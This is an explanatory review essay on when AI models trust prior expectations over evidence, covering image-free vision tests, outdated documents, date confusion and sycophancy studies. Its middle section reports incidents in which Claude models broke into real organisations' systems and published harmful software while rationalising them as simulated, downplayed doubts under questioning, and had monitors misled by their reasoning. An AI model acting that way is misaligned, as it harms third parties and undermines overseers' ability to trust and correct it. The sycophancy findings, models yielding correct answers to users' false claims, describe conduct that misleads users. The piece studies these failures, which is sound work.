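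Four models also took six standard tests of visual understanding without the pictures, and kept 70–80% of their normal scores on average. That figure overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. A model that scores 75% on yes-or-no questions with the pictures, and guesses at random without them, still keeps two-thirds of its score. But luck can't fully explain the results on a five-option microscopy test, where random guessing would score 20%. GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the pictures and 44% without them, so it kept more than half of its advantage over chance.

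Much of this reflects how people write the tests. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points, so many of the answers must have been guessable from the wording. It's harder to explain why GPT-5.1 did worse on three tests when the researchers told it the image was missing and asked it to guess. The researchers suspect models work differently when they assume an image is there, but didn't look inside the models to check. The instruction may simply have made the model more cautious.

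### Differences between model generations

The blank images Hong and Quan used were plain black, so the models had evidence that something was wrong. Sound refusals were the most common result, but in 28.1% of cases the models registered that the image was blank and still invented an answer. An earlier version of the paper put that share at 75.9% and reported no sound refusals. Its test had counted many explicit refusals as inventions, and Hong and Quan have withdrawn the figure.

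The averages conceal very large differences between models.

| Model | Correct with the real image | Invented an answer to a black image | Named objects missing from an unrelated photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 75.8% | 1.1% | 14.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 75.1% | 4.7% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 73.5% | 40.4% | 9.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 72.1% | 45.8% | 15.1% |
| Molmo2 4B | 71.3% | 99.4% | 37.1% |
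| Pixtral 12B | 66.9% | 91.0% | 54.2% |

Molmo2 and the smaller Qwen2.5-VL are about equally accurate on real images, but Molmo2 answered nearly every question about a black image. The clearest improvement came with a new generation of models. Qwen2.5-VL invented answers for four or five in ten black images, and its successor almost never did. Hong and Quan think changes in the later stages of training are responsible, though they can't separate these from the other differences between the two generations. Larger models weren't reliably better. The larger Llama 3.2 invented answers for 76% of black images, compared with 46% for the smaller one.

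These failures are also hard to spot from the responses alone. Two people read a sample of the responses without knowing which model had written them. Among the responses where the model had registered the blank, they agreed on 25 invented answers, and 20 of these gave no hint that anything was wrong with the picture.

A model that refuses to describe a black rectangle may still follow its expectations when there is something to see. When given an unrelated photograph, the Qwen3-VL models still named objects that weren't in it 12–14% of the time. They were also among the 16 models in CounterCount, all of which did worse on altered pictures. It's probably easier to train a model to notice that a picture is missing than to notice a changed detail, such as an extra leg.

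### Are the test pictures to blame?

Most of the altered pictures come from image generators, which also tend to draw what is usual. Vo and colleagues asked one for an Audi with five rings in its logo and often got the normal four. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), reviewers accepted only 110 of 302 generated pictures for a counting test, compared with about nine in ten for tests of colour and shape. Some pictures were rejected only because they were ambiguous or badly drawn. Without such a review, a benchmark would contain many pictures that don't match their labels, and it would mark models wrong for describing them accurately.

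CounterCount had that review, and people's near-perfect scores suggest that few flawed images remained. The quality of the 2025 benchmark's images is less certain, because people working under a time limit scored from about 45% to 96% on it. But Vo and colleagues drew their flags, chessboards and game boards with ordinary code, and the models failed on those too, so flaws in generated images can't be the whole explanation.

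There is less evidence from real photographs. Vankadaru and DuTell tested three older models on natural photographs and found that accuracy was 22 to 37 points lower when the photograph contradicted the answer a model gave without seeing it. However, that answer was mostly a habitual yes or no rather than one based on knowledge of the world, such as how many legs a dog has.

CounterCount's human scores also need to be interpreted with some care. A majority of 25 people can be right even if ten of them are wrong. The researchers also admitted only people who had done well on a trial set in which six of the ten pictures were altered, so participants had good reason to expect unusual counts in the real test. The models had no such practice, but the warning gave them much the same information and closed only about a tenth of the gap.

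### Do the newest models still fail?

Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on original images to 46.7% on altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. Their prompts reminded the models of the usual fact before asking the question, so some of the drops may come from the wording rather than from what the models learned in training.

CounterCount includes more recent models, but Alzahrani and colleagues switched off reasoning for the main test and limited answers to a few words. They tried longer reasoning only on four open-weight models. The 47.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 was therefore measured without reasoning. It might do considerably better with reasoning, but the other four models improved only slightly, so there is little reason to expect that the gap would close.

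The newest models in these studies did much better on a different task. Vankadaru and DuTell gave their odd scenes to GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. On the pictures also used in a cropping test, expectation overrode what the full picture showed in only two to four cases per model. The models were clearly using the right part of the image. When the researchers cropped a picture to the odd object, the models gave the answer that object supported 83–91% of the time, compared with 30–51% for a random crop of the same size.

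That is an improvement on the open-weight models, which followed expectation in roughly a fifth to a third of such scenes. But it doesn't show whether the newest models can count the legs on a five-legged dog. An eagle on a pirate's shoulder is a large, distinct object, and a model only has to recognise it. The scenes also come from a public collection released in 2023, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

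## When do models trust their training or briefing over new evidence?

A clear picture of a five-legged dog is reliable evidence, so a model that says the dog has four legs is wrong. Written evidence is harder to judge, because a document can be false, out of date or written to deceive. When a document contradicts what a model learned in training, the model can go wrong either by believing the document or by rejecting it.

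### Testing memory against documents

When a document contradicts what a model learned in training, researchers call it a knowledge conflict. To create one, they first ask the model a question without the document and keep the question if the model answers correctly. They then ask it again with a document that gives a different answer, and record which answer the model gives. Without the first step, they couldn't tell whether a model that gives the document's answer could have answered correctly on its own.

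ClashEval (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) was an early test of this kind. The models tested often gave up a correct answer for a false one in a document, but they did so less often when the false answer was more implausible.

A careful reasoner would do the same. Suppose a fairly reliable document gives a figure for a medicine's dose, with a likelihood ratio of 100 to 1 in the figure's favour. If the figure is only slightly unusual, the prior odds might be 10 to 1 against it, and reading the document shifts them to 10 to 1 in favour. If the figure is a thousand times the normal dose, the prior odds might be 100,000 to 1 against it, and they are still 1,000 to 1 against it after reading. Reasoning this way protects a reader from absurd errors, but it also makes surprising truths harder to accept.

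ClashEval's documents were false by design. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, instead used advice that had once been correct. They collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. A typical legal reversal is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end a forty-year-old doctrine that courts should defer to federal agencies. For each reversal, the researchers measured how often an outdated document made a model abandon the current answer:

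share overturned = answers right without the document but wrong with it ÷ answers right without it

In the simplest version of the test, the outdated document was a single line giving its year and recommendation, and the prompt gave no guidance on whether to trust it. The document led a Qwen model to abandon 37% of its correct answers and a Llama model to abandon 30%. Random variation between repeated answers probably explains few of these changes, because the models followed matching up-to-date documents in 97–100% of trials.

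When the prompt told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, the shares rose to 75% and 66%. These figures are harder to interpret because an operator who gives that instruction may well have checked the documents, so obeying it can be sensible. With the instruction, results for four open-weight models ranged from 17% in software to 91% in medicine, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. Knowing more didn't help much either. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly on its own, but a single outdated document overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers it had got right.

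Trusting training more would not always help, because training also goes out of date. Without a document, twelve models correctly answered nearly every question about long-settled medical reversals. On recent reversals, Claude Opus 4.5 got 87% right, GPT-4o 76% and the smaller Qwen model 61%. The recent questions may also have been harder in other ways, but at least some of these errors probably came from outdated knowledge, which a current document could correct. A model that always prefers its memory will miss those corrections, but always preferring the document would make it repeat any withdrawn advice the document contains.

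To choose well, a model has to work out whether a document still applies. Ahmed and colleagues tested this with 50 of the reversals. For each one, they showed four models an old document twice, changing only the date on which the question was supposedly asked. The document's advice was still valid on one date but not the other, yet changing the date had little effect on the answers. When the prompt also stated when the advice had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases and the largest Llama model in at least 47.

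It can be reasonable to give a document's date little weight by itself, because much old advice is still good and the date doesn't show whether anyone has withdrawn it. But in the main experiment the models knew the newer answer, because they gave it when there was no document. They could have combined that knowledge with the document's age and concluded that the advice had changed. In a separate experiment, models sometimes identified a document as outdated or doubtful and followed it anyway, much as some AI judges deferred to a reviewer's note that contradicted their own findings.

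### Expectations about the present

Models can also rely on their training for too long, especially when something has changed since it ended. A model's training data stops at a certain date, called its knowledge cutoff, but people may use the model for a year or more afterwards.

Models tend to place the present near their training cutoff. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* by giving models the opening words "In 1960 there" and looking at the verb that followed. A model that continues with "was" treats 1960 as past. The researchers repeated this for other years and noted the first one for which "is", "are" or "will" became more likely than "was" or "were". In 13 models trained only to predict text, that year was on average within 0.85 years of the cutoff.

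Telling a model the date only partly corrects this. When the researchers stated a year in the prompt, models gave that year as the current one 94.6% of the time, but their choice of verbs matched it only 1.7% of the time. A model can give the right year when asked and still write as if it were earlier. These models were small by current standards, and the larger ones in everyday use may behave differently.

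In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, told an early version of Google's Gemini 3 that the year was 2025, but the model didn't accept it. He showed it articles and images from that year, and it called them fabricated. By his account, it accepted the date only after he turned on its web search.

Gemini had some reason to be suspicious, since people do try to trick chatbots and AI can produce convincing fakes. But nobody can use a model before its training ends, so a model should expect the current date to be later than anything in its training data, by an unknown amount. Gemini judged the evidence using a prior that was wrong for the setting, so an article from 2025 looked fake because it seemed to come from the future. If the model also counts the apparent fake as proof that the user is tricking it, every new piece of evidence makes it more confident in the wrong date.

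Some chatbots denied that US forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Brian Barrett, an editor at Wired, asked several chatbots about the capture within hours. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen," and suggested that sensational headlines or misinformation had caused the confusion. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, also denied it. According to Barrett, Claude and Google's chatbot searched the web and answered correctly. Gary Marcus discusses Barrett's account in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

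The version of ChatGPT that Barrett used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. Its training data would have contained no reports of the capture whether or not it happened, so their absence was no evidence either way. The model still had a reason for doubt, because foreign forces rarely capture a sitting president. But that was a reason to check, or to explain that its knowledge stopped in 2024, rather than to tell the user flatly that the capture hadn't happened.

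People disagreed about the cause. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises language models, argued that they are stuck in the past because of how developers build them. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) blamed the decision not to search. When the magazine's researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the underlying model in two days, so old training data can't be the whole explanation.

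Both explanations can be true, because an outdated memory does less harm when the system checks it. However, Marcus found that the problem had apparently been fixed within a couple of hours of the first reports, so the system may have answered correctly on 5 January because it had been repaired rather than because it searches only sometimes.

Perplexity's failure seems to have begun before its model wrote an answer. A spokesperson told Wired that the system had flagged the question as likely fraud and given it less computing power. If so, an early expectation about the question limited how much evidence the system gathered. Better reasoning wouldn't have helped if the system never retrieved the news.

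Neither incident shows how often such failures happen. People share a chatbot's absurd answers more often than its sensible ones, and nobody counted how many others asked about Maduro and got the right answer. Each incident also has several possible causes, because outsiders usually can't see the chatbot's instructions or know whether its maker has since changed it. The experiments with outdated documents use a known number of questions and change one thing at a time, but the documents are a line long and a wrong answer has no consequences.

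### A false briefing

A model can also get its expectations from the people who set its task. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected, and they gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic discovered this only later, when it searched its records of past tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) added a fourth incident and examined the first three in detail.

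Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that worried the company most. It published harmful software in a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model saw many signs that it was on the real internet but explained away nearly all of them.

| What Mythos 5 found | How it explained this |
|---|---|
| Protection against bots on a sign-up page | Wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet", then decided one step later that the internet was probably simulated |
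| Many real web addresses | Evidence of a "very elaborate" simulation |
| Genuine security certificates | Signs of a fake, because it didn't recognise the issuers |
| A date in 2026 | Proof that someone had staged the environment |
| Automated scanners installing its software | Scripted characters in the exercise |

The mistake about the date is the same kind that Gemini 3 made. The model expected the present to be earlier than it was, so it treated a correct date as evidence of a fake.

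The briefing gave Mythos 5 good reason to expect a simulation, and its training may have too. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulated, which may lead models to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure. Designers of these exercises also try to make them realistic, so one realistic detail is only weak evidence that the internet is real. Suppose the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 for a simulation, and each sign of reality favours the real internet by only 2 to 1. One sign lowers the odds of a simulation to 500 to 1, and it takes ten independent signs to make them about even.

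The signs that Mythos 5 was in a real environment weren't fully independent, because anyone who builds one convincing fake website can probably build several. Each new sign should therefore have shifted the odds less than an independent one would. But to explain everything it saw, the model had to assume an ever larger simulation, and few designers would build a working copy of the whole internet for a single exercise. The model never systematically tested its assumption that it was in a simulation.

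Anthropic showed each piece of computer output from the incident, without the surrounding conversation, to a separate copy of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labelled its evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps.

Part of that gap is justified, because the model's prompt ruled out internet access, which was a good reason to expect a simulation, and the separate copies didn't see that prompt. The comparison shows that the context changed the model's reading a great deal, but not how much of the change was justified.

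An unreleased internal research model at Anthropic spent a long time testing whether the internet it was using was real. It found genuine security certificates, but also apparent signs of a simulation, including replies that seemed too fast and the absence of a well-known public file store. It concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the internet. Separate copies of the model judged that 66% of this evidence pointed to the real internet, but during the run the model read only 31% that way. When asked about this afterwards, it always admitted at least some bias.

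While searching for its fictional target, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name. It recognised that the company was real, but wrongly assumed that this was part of the exercise because it could reach the company's website. When Anthropic paused the record of the run at various points and asked the model whether it had permission, it said yes 75% of the time. When then asked who had given permission, it always admitted that it had none.

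Anthropic then replayed parts of the run with one detail changed. Adding evidence that the company was a long-established business made almost no difference, and Opus 4.7 still engaged with the company's systems in about two-thirds of replays. When a notice on those systems said access wasn't allowed, the model engaged in 23% of replays, mostly only to read. A direct message from the operator forbidding access stopped the engagement completely. The model's mistake was about permission, so more evidence that the company was real couldn't have corrected it.

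### False belief or ignored suspicion?

In July, Anthropic treated the incidents mainly as operational failures. Its prompt had given the models false information, and it thought their belief that they were in a simulation was arguably reasonable. By September, it had decided that the models' writing didn't justify such strong claims about what they believed. It now said the models had favoured interpretations that let them continue and had been reckless about possible harm.

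Clearer evidence should stop a model that sincerely but wrongly believes it is in a simulation. If the model already suspects the truth and carries on, clearer evidence may change what it writes but not what it does. Anthropic tested this by replaying the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the software, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model noted that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead with actions outside the test environment stayed at about 45%.

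This is the best evidence that Mythos 5 ignored a suspicion, and its answers to questions also suggest that it did. In one exchange, the model put the chance that the target was real at 5%. When the questioner asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to 1–2% or less, although it had no new evidence. In 56% of the cases where the model admitted some chance of real harm and was asked why it was continuing, it then claimed to be certain that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7% of them.

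Soon after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged possible real-world effects in about 88% of its answers. Later in the first half of the run, that figure was usually below 25%, even though the evidence that it was on the real internet had grown. The model acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when the questioner described the answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't read, compared with 13% otherwise. When Anthropic tried to read the model's internal states, it found weak hints of doubts that the model hadn't written down.

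There is also evidence that Mythos 5 falsely believed the system was simulated. When Anthropic added a line explicitly stating that the system was live on the public internet, the model never continued with its original plan, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The evidence is stronger for the research model. It always backed off when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real, and never did when the inserted statement described the internet as simulated.

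The replays have weaknesses. They started partway through a run, with earlier harmful steps already in the record, and a model may continue a pattern it finds there. The wording of questions changed the answers, and other AI models did most of the scoring. A model that says a target "may be real" also doesn't necessarily believe that it is, and researchers at Anthropic disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

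Mythos 5 most likely started from a false expectation and then gave too little weight to its own doubts, perhaps partly because it was already committed to a course of action. When Anthropic added a reminder to use only the systems named in the task, the model stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40% if three of its own steps came in between. People also give less weight to evidence against a choice they have already made.

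Even a sincere belief that it was in a simulation wouldn't have justified what Mythos 5 did. If finishing a step in a simulation gains 1 point and harming a real organisation loses 1,000, the step is worth taking only if the chance that the organisation is real is below about 0.1%. These values are only illustrative, but the model's own estimates of 1–5% were far enough above that threshold that it should have stopped and asked, even without knowing whether the internet was real.

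The false statement about internet access wasn't necessary either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests in which Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave the same model internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model still went beyond the limits of the test and affected real people and organisations. This weakens the July explanation, but doesn't rule out a false belief. The network the model had to break into was simulated, so it could still have mistaken outside systems for part of the exercise.

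A model's account of its situation can also mislead its monitors. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

### Learning from a single incident

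The research model also shows that a single run can mislead. Near the end of the original incident, it recognised the name of a real company and stopped. In July, Anthropic noted that only this model, its newest, had stopped, which was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but cautioned that three incidents were too few to be sure. When Anthropic later replayed that moment many times, the model backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of replays, so the original result was probably luck.

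The incidents revealed a weakness that controlled tests had missed. Before July, Anthropic had never tested its models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted limits. It has since built one, and in 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

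The newer models took such actions only after stating that they were in a simulation, and this time they were right. A model that recognises a simulation may behave better or worse on real systems, but Anthropic can't safely run this test on the real internet to find out.

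## Does a user's stated belief change how a model reads its input?

Anthropic's models got a false expectation from their instructions, but a user can also create one by stating a belief, for example by uploading a pathology slide and saying it looks benign. If the model then describes benign tissue, the user can't tell whether it based the description on the slide or on the remark.

Sycophancy also includes praising a user's bad poem or taking their side in a quarrel. For oversight, it matters more whether a user's stated belief about an image, document or record changes what the model says it contains.

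### Why models agree with users

The usual explanation is that models learn to agree from training on human approval. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, agreeing earns a higher score.

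Much of the early support for this explanation came from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The study found that models wrongly admitted to mistakes when challenged, matched their feedback to users' opinions and repeated users' errors, as summarised in *SycoPhantasy* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026). According to *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), it also found that human raters preferred sycophantic answers to correct ones at significant rates. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that it often remained unclear whether the problem came from the learned scores, the training algorithm or both.

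Even if models learned to agree with users because agreement won approval, they may not be seeking approval when they agree. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four recent models exam questions along with a user's wrong answer. They told the models either that the user would see the reply or that only an independent grader would. The wrong answer swayed the models about equally in both cases, whereas a model trying to please the user should agree less when the user can't see the reply.

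Training on approval could still be the cause, because a habit learned that way might persist when there is nobody to please. The models were also more likely to follow an unsupported claim from the user than the same claim from a neutral third party, so they seem to give the user's word some extra weight.

Shapira and colleagues then identified 1,000 weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that supported sycophancy in two small open-weight models, and set those weights to zero. The models became less likely to agree with users' errors, but also less likely to accept correct information from experts and reference works. Sycophancy seems to depend partly on the same mechanisms that let a model learn from its prompt.

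### Talking a model out of a correct answer

*Talked Out of the Truth* tested five models on clock faces, pathology images, maths problems with figures, and photographs that invite racial stereotypes. The researchers kept only the questions that a model answered correctly on its own, then asked them again with a claim that a wrong answer was correct. The claim came either with the question or in a second message, after the model had answered.

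| Model | Moved to the wrong answer when the claim came with the question | Moved when the claim came after the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 59.6% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 43.4% | 44.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.9% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.0% | 23.6% |

Committing to an answer before seeing the user's claim helped Grok a great deal, but it didn't help most of the other models. On pathology images, the share of Claude's responses with sycophantic reasoning rose from 76% to 96% when the user made the claim after Claude had answered.

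The researchers worded the claim in five ways. When it came with the question, the bare statement "The answer is X" moved the most answers, 58% on average. A claim to be an expert moved 45%, "I believe" moved 30%, and "I am absolutely convinced" moved only 24%. The last result is odd if models are trying to please, since an emphatic user presumably cares more about agreement. A bare statement may work better because it looks like information supplied with the question, while "I believe" marks it as an opinion. When the researchers paraphrased the claims, the order of the weaker wordings changed, but the bare statement still came first on average and the claim of expertise second.

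Some of this yielding may have been reasonable. The pathology questions had yes-or-no answers, so a model that guessed would be right half the time and have little reason to defend its guess against someone claiming expertise. When the researchers looked only at the 126 questions that all five models had answered correctly on their own, the share of responses with sycophantic reasoning fell from 43.5% to 23.9% for Claude and from 17.9% to 6.0% for Gemini. This suggests that models yield more when they are unsure. However, half of these questions came from the stereotype set, where most models rarely yielded.

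More reasoning doesn't reliably help an unsure model resist a user's wrong belief. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), three models moved from an uncertain answer to the user's wrong belief more often when reasoning was on. With reasoning, Qwen did so 56.1% of the time and Doubao 39.8%. *Talked Out of the Truth* found no consistent link between the length of a model's reasoning and its sycophancy.

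### Changed readings and changed reports

To decide whether a model's reasoning was sycophantic, the researchers had AI judges look for four signs. Suppose a clock shows 3:40 and the user says it shows 4:40. The signs might look like this (the examples are invented):

| Sign | Example |
|---|---|
| Altered description | "The hour hand is just past the 4." |
| Reconsidering because of the user's belief | "The user says 4:40, so I must have misread the hour hand." |
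| Rationalisation | "This looks like 3:40, but the hour hand is close enough to the 4 to make it 4:40." |
| Reversal without new evidence | "The hour hand is between 3 and 4, so it's 3:40. The answer is 4:40." |

An altered description of the clock is a changed reading, at least in the model's written reasoning, while a reversal is a changed report. Reconsidering and rationalising can involve either. Someone checking the model's reasoning can spot a reversal from the text alone, but must look at the clock to catch an altered description.

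The researchers didn't report how often each sign appeared, but they had a judge mark where the reasoning first went wrong. With clocks, the first error was in the description of the image in 86–100% of cases, depending on the model. With the stereotype photographs, it was usually where the model brought up the user's belief, and pathology was a mixture of the two. These figures are rough, since people labelling the same responses often disagreed about where the first error was. A wrong description also may not reflect what the model registered, since Hong and Quan found with blank images that a model can register one thing and describe another.

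The researchers also ran an experiment that didn't depend on interpreting the text. They took questions on which a model had adopted the user's claim under all five wordings, and replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had produced without pressure. The image and the user's claim stayed in place, and the model only had to write the final answer. On maths problems, 79.2% of the answers became correct, so most of the errors had arisen in the reasoning. On pathology images, only 31.4% did. In most pathology cases, the model still gave the user's answer despite having its own correct reasoning to work from.

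It is sometimes reasonable for a user's belief to affect how a model reads an image. If a slide is blurred, for example, a pathologist's opinion is a sensible guide to what the smudges are. But if the pathologist then takes the model's description as confirmation, they are counting their own opinion twice.

### Disagreement without a reason

Users often object to an answer without saying why. Rabby, Papon and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, asked 13 models whether images showed something morally wrong, then disagreed with each answer. Most of the models date from around 2025 or earlier. On real-world images, open-weight models changed their judgement 33.5% of the time on average, and proprietary models 7.3%. On synthetic images, the figures were 42.9% and 16.4%.

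A change of mind can be for better or worse. A harmful flip turns a correct answer into a wrong one, and a helpful flip does the reverse. The effect on accuracy depends on how often the model was right to begin with:

change in accuracy = share wrong at first × helpful flip rate − share right at first × harmful flip rate

On the real-world images, InternVL3.5 38B changed 61% of its correct answers and 72% of its wrong ones. A model that changed answers at random would change both equally often, so InternVL did only slightly better than random. Qwen-VL-Max was clearly more likely to change an answer that was wrong, changing 50% of its wrong answers and 17% of its correct ones. But by the formula, disagreement would still lower its accuracy if more than about 75% of its initial answers were correct.

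GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro seldom gave up a correct answer and almost never corrected a wrong one. Rabby and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and willingness to correct errors. Results for Qwen-VL-Max suggest that the trade-off isn't strict, since a model can get better at recognizing which of its answers are weak.

Qwen2-VL 2B seems to have answered "wrong" to any objection, so some of the flips weren't agreement with the user. When the user objected, it called over 99.9% of the real-world images morally wrong, and it never withdrew that judgement when the user disputed it. GPT-4o's low rate may understate the user's influence, because the measure leaves out undecided answers, which rose from 22% to 45% after the user disagreed.

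### Questions that assume an answer

In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) distinguished between a user stating a belief and a user asking for support for it. Their prompts gave a user's opinion on one of ten topics, such as abortion or whether gravity makes objects fall, and then asked a yes-or-no question. Some prompts also told the model to focus on evidence that supported or challenged the user's view. The researchers balanced the prompts so that a model that ignored the user would give the favoured answer half the time.

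A stated belief alone had little effect. The six models matched it 47–57% of the time, and only Qwen 2.5 and GPT-5 Nano did so reliably more than half the time. Asking for one-sided evidence had a much larger effect. Models then gave the requested answer between 59% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 84% (Gemini 3 Pro) of the time. Even on basic facts in biology, physics and maths, they gave it 63–75% of the time on average. Some models denied that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees and justified this by bringing up curved surfaces, much like the rationalisations about clocks.

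A model might treat such a request as a debating exercise, so following it doesn't show that the model misjudged the facts. A user who reads only the "no" would still be misinformed. The small effect of belief alone is probably due partly to the topics, because a user's opinion should hardly move a model on facts as basic as the effects of gravity. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an earlier test in which "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average.

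A question can also take something for granted without stating a belief. *PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on pictures that contained one object but not a similar-looking one, such as a newspaper but no magazine. When asked whether the missing object was there, the models were right 77.8% of the time. When asked where it was, only 43.5% of their answers avoided the false assumption that it was there. That figure rose to 72.8% when the missing object didn't resemble anything in the picture.

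Five of the models could also reason before answering, and doing so lowered their average score on the hardest questions from 60.9% to 40.2%. If a model's reasoning starts with locating the magazine, it already assumes that there is one, and further reasoning may only produce justifications for calling the newspaper a magazine. Wang and colleagues cite a related mistake in people, from a 1975 study by the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus. Questions that assumed an object was present made witnesses more likely to report later that they had seen it.

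A model that answers a question without correcting the user's mistake may just be polite. If someone calls a newspaper a magazine and asks where it is, the most useful reply may be to point to the newspaper. In *FPCO-Dialog*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026) had users repeatedly misdescribe part of an image to 20 models, for instance by calling a train a bus. The models corrected about 56% of mistakes about what something was, 41% of mistakes about features such as colour, and 15% of mistakes about location. Ma and colleagues caution that a model may stay silent because it is being cooperative or because it didn't notice the mistake. In either case, someone who asks where in a log an agent received approval, when it never did, may not find out that the approval is missing.

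In *FramingQA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) asked nine open-weight models about written legal, financial and medical cases, changing which answer the question suggested. In one example, a model agreed that a query about suing a chain store was about courts, then also agreed that it was a consumer question, although only the first was correct. Models with good average accuracy could still score near zero when they had to answer every version of a case's question correctly to pass that case. But this standard is very strict because each case had at least 54 yes-or-no versions. A model that got 95% of them right, with its errors scattered at random, would pass only about 6% of cases.

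### When should a model give way?

A user may know things that the model doesn't, such as a patient's history or that a clock is an hour slow. Even without such knowledge, a user's opinion is evidence if users are right more often than chance. Suppose a user answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, which gives their answer a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1. If the model's own reading favours "yes" by 9 to 1 and the user says "no", the odds fall to 9 to 4, and the model should still answer "yes". If its reading favours "yes" by only 2 to 1, the odds become 2 to 1 for "no", and it should answer "no". The model shouldn't adjust the odds again if the user just repeats the claim.

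A single test with a wrong claim can't distinguish sensible updating from mere agreement, because both produce the same wrong answer. Researchers can tell them apart by varying the quality of the evidence. A model that weighs evidence should change its answer more often when the source is reliable and when it was uncertain to begin with, while a model that merely agrees should side with the user in either case.

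By this test, models weigh a source's credibility rather than simply agreeing with the user. Shapira and colleagues attributed the same wrong answer to different sources and found that experts, reference works and tools swayed models far more than the user did. Models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

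Models can still give the user too much weight. Shapira and colleagues also measured how often models changed their answers when half of the suggestions were correct. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 78% of suggestions from the user and 98% of those from a source described as trustworthy. Claude Opus 5 accepted 21% and 27%, respectively. Opus looks far less sycophantic, but it also rejected most suggestions from the trustworthy source, including ones that would have corrected its mistakes. Instructions not to defer to the user also made models less willing to accept information from other sources.

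## Why can a model register the evidence and still answer from expectation?

Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, asked Llama 3, a small open-weight language model, to decode "jogjefm" by moving each letter back one place in the alphabet. The model worked out all seven letters correctly (i, n, f, i, d, e, l) but then answered "infield" instead of "infidel". The AI judge made a similar mistake when it confirmed that every row had arrived in a database migration and then judged the migration a failure.

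In both cases, the model's text contained the right answer. When the text doesn't contain it, researchers have to look for it inside the model. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers called activations. A stack of layers revises these numbers, and the last layer turns them into a probability for every possible next token. With an open-weight model, researchers can read the activations at any layer, or change them and see whether the answer changes.

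### The pull of common words

Zhang and colleagues tested a model on three tasks in which every question has one right answer, but some answers are much more common in ordinary text than others. The model counted a row of identical letters, decoded shifted words, and joined the first letters of several words into an acronym. It did better when the answer was a common word or a round number. In the counting task, it did well on multiples of ten but was wrong every time for most other lengths.

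This pattern probably comes from training. A language model learns by predicting the next token of existing text, and its penalty for each prediction is

penalty = −log(probability given to the token that actually came next)

To keep the penalty low, the model has to learn how common each word and number is, as well as what the context implies. Suppose a row has 43 letters, and the model's rough count favours 43 over 40 by 3 to 1. If "40" is ten times as common as "43" in the training text, the combined odds are 10 to 3 for "40". This would be a sensible way to read a smudged number in a newspaper, but the test used all lengths from 1 to 100 equally often, so the model had no good reason to expect 40 more than 43 before counting. In the cipher and acronym tasks, the letters fully determine the answer, so expectations about words should make no difference.

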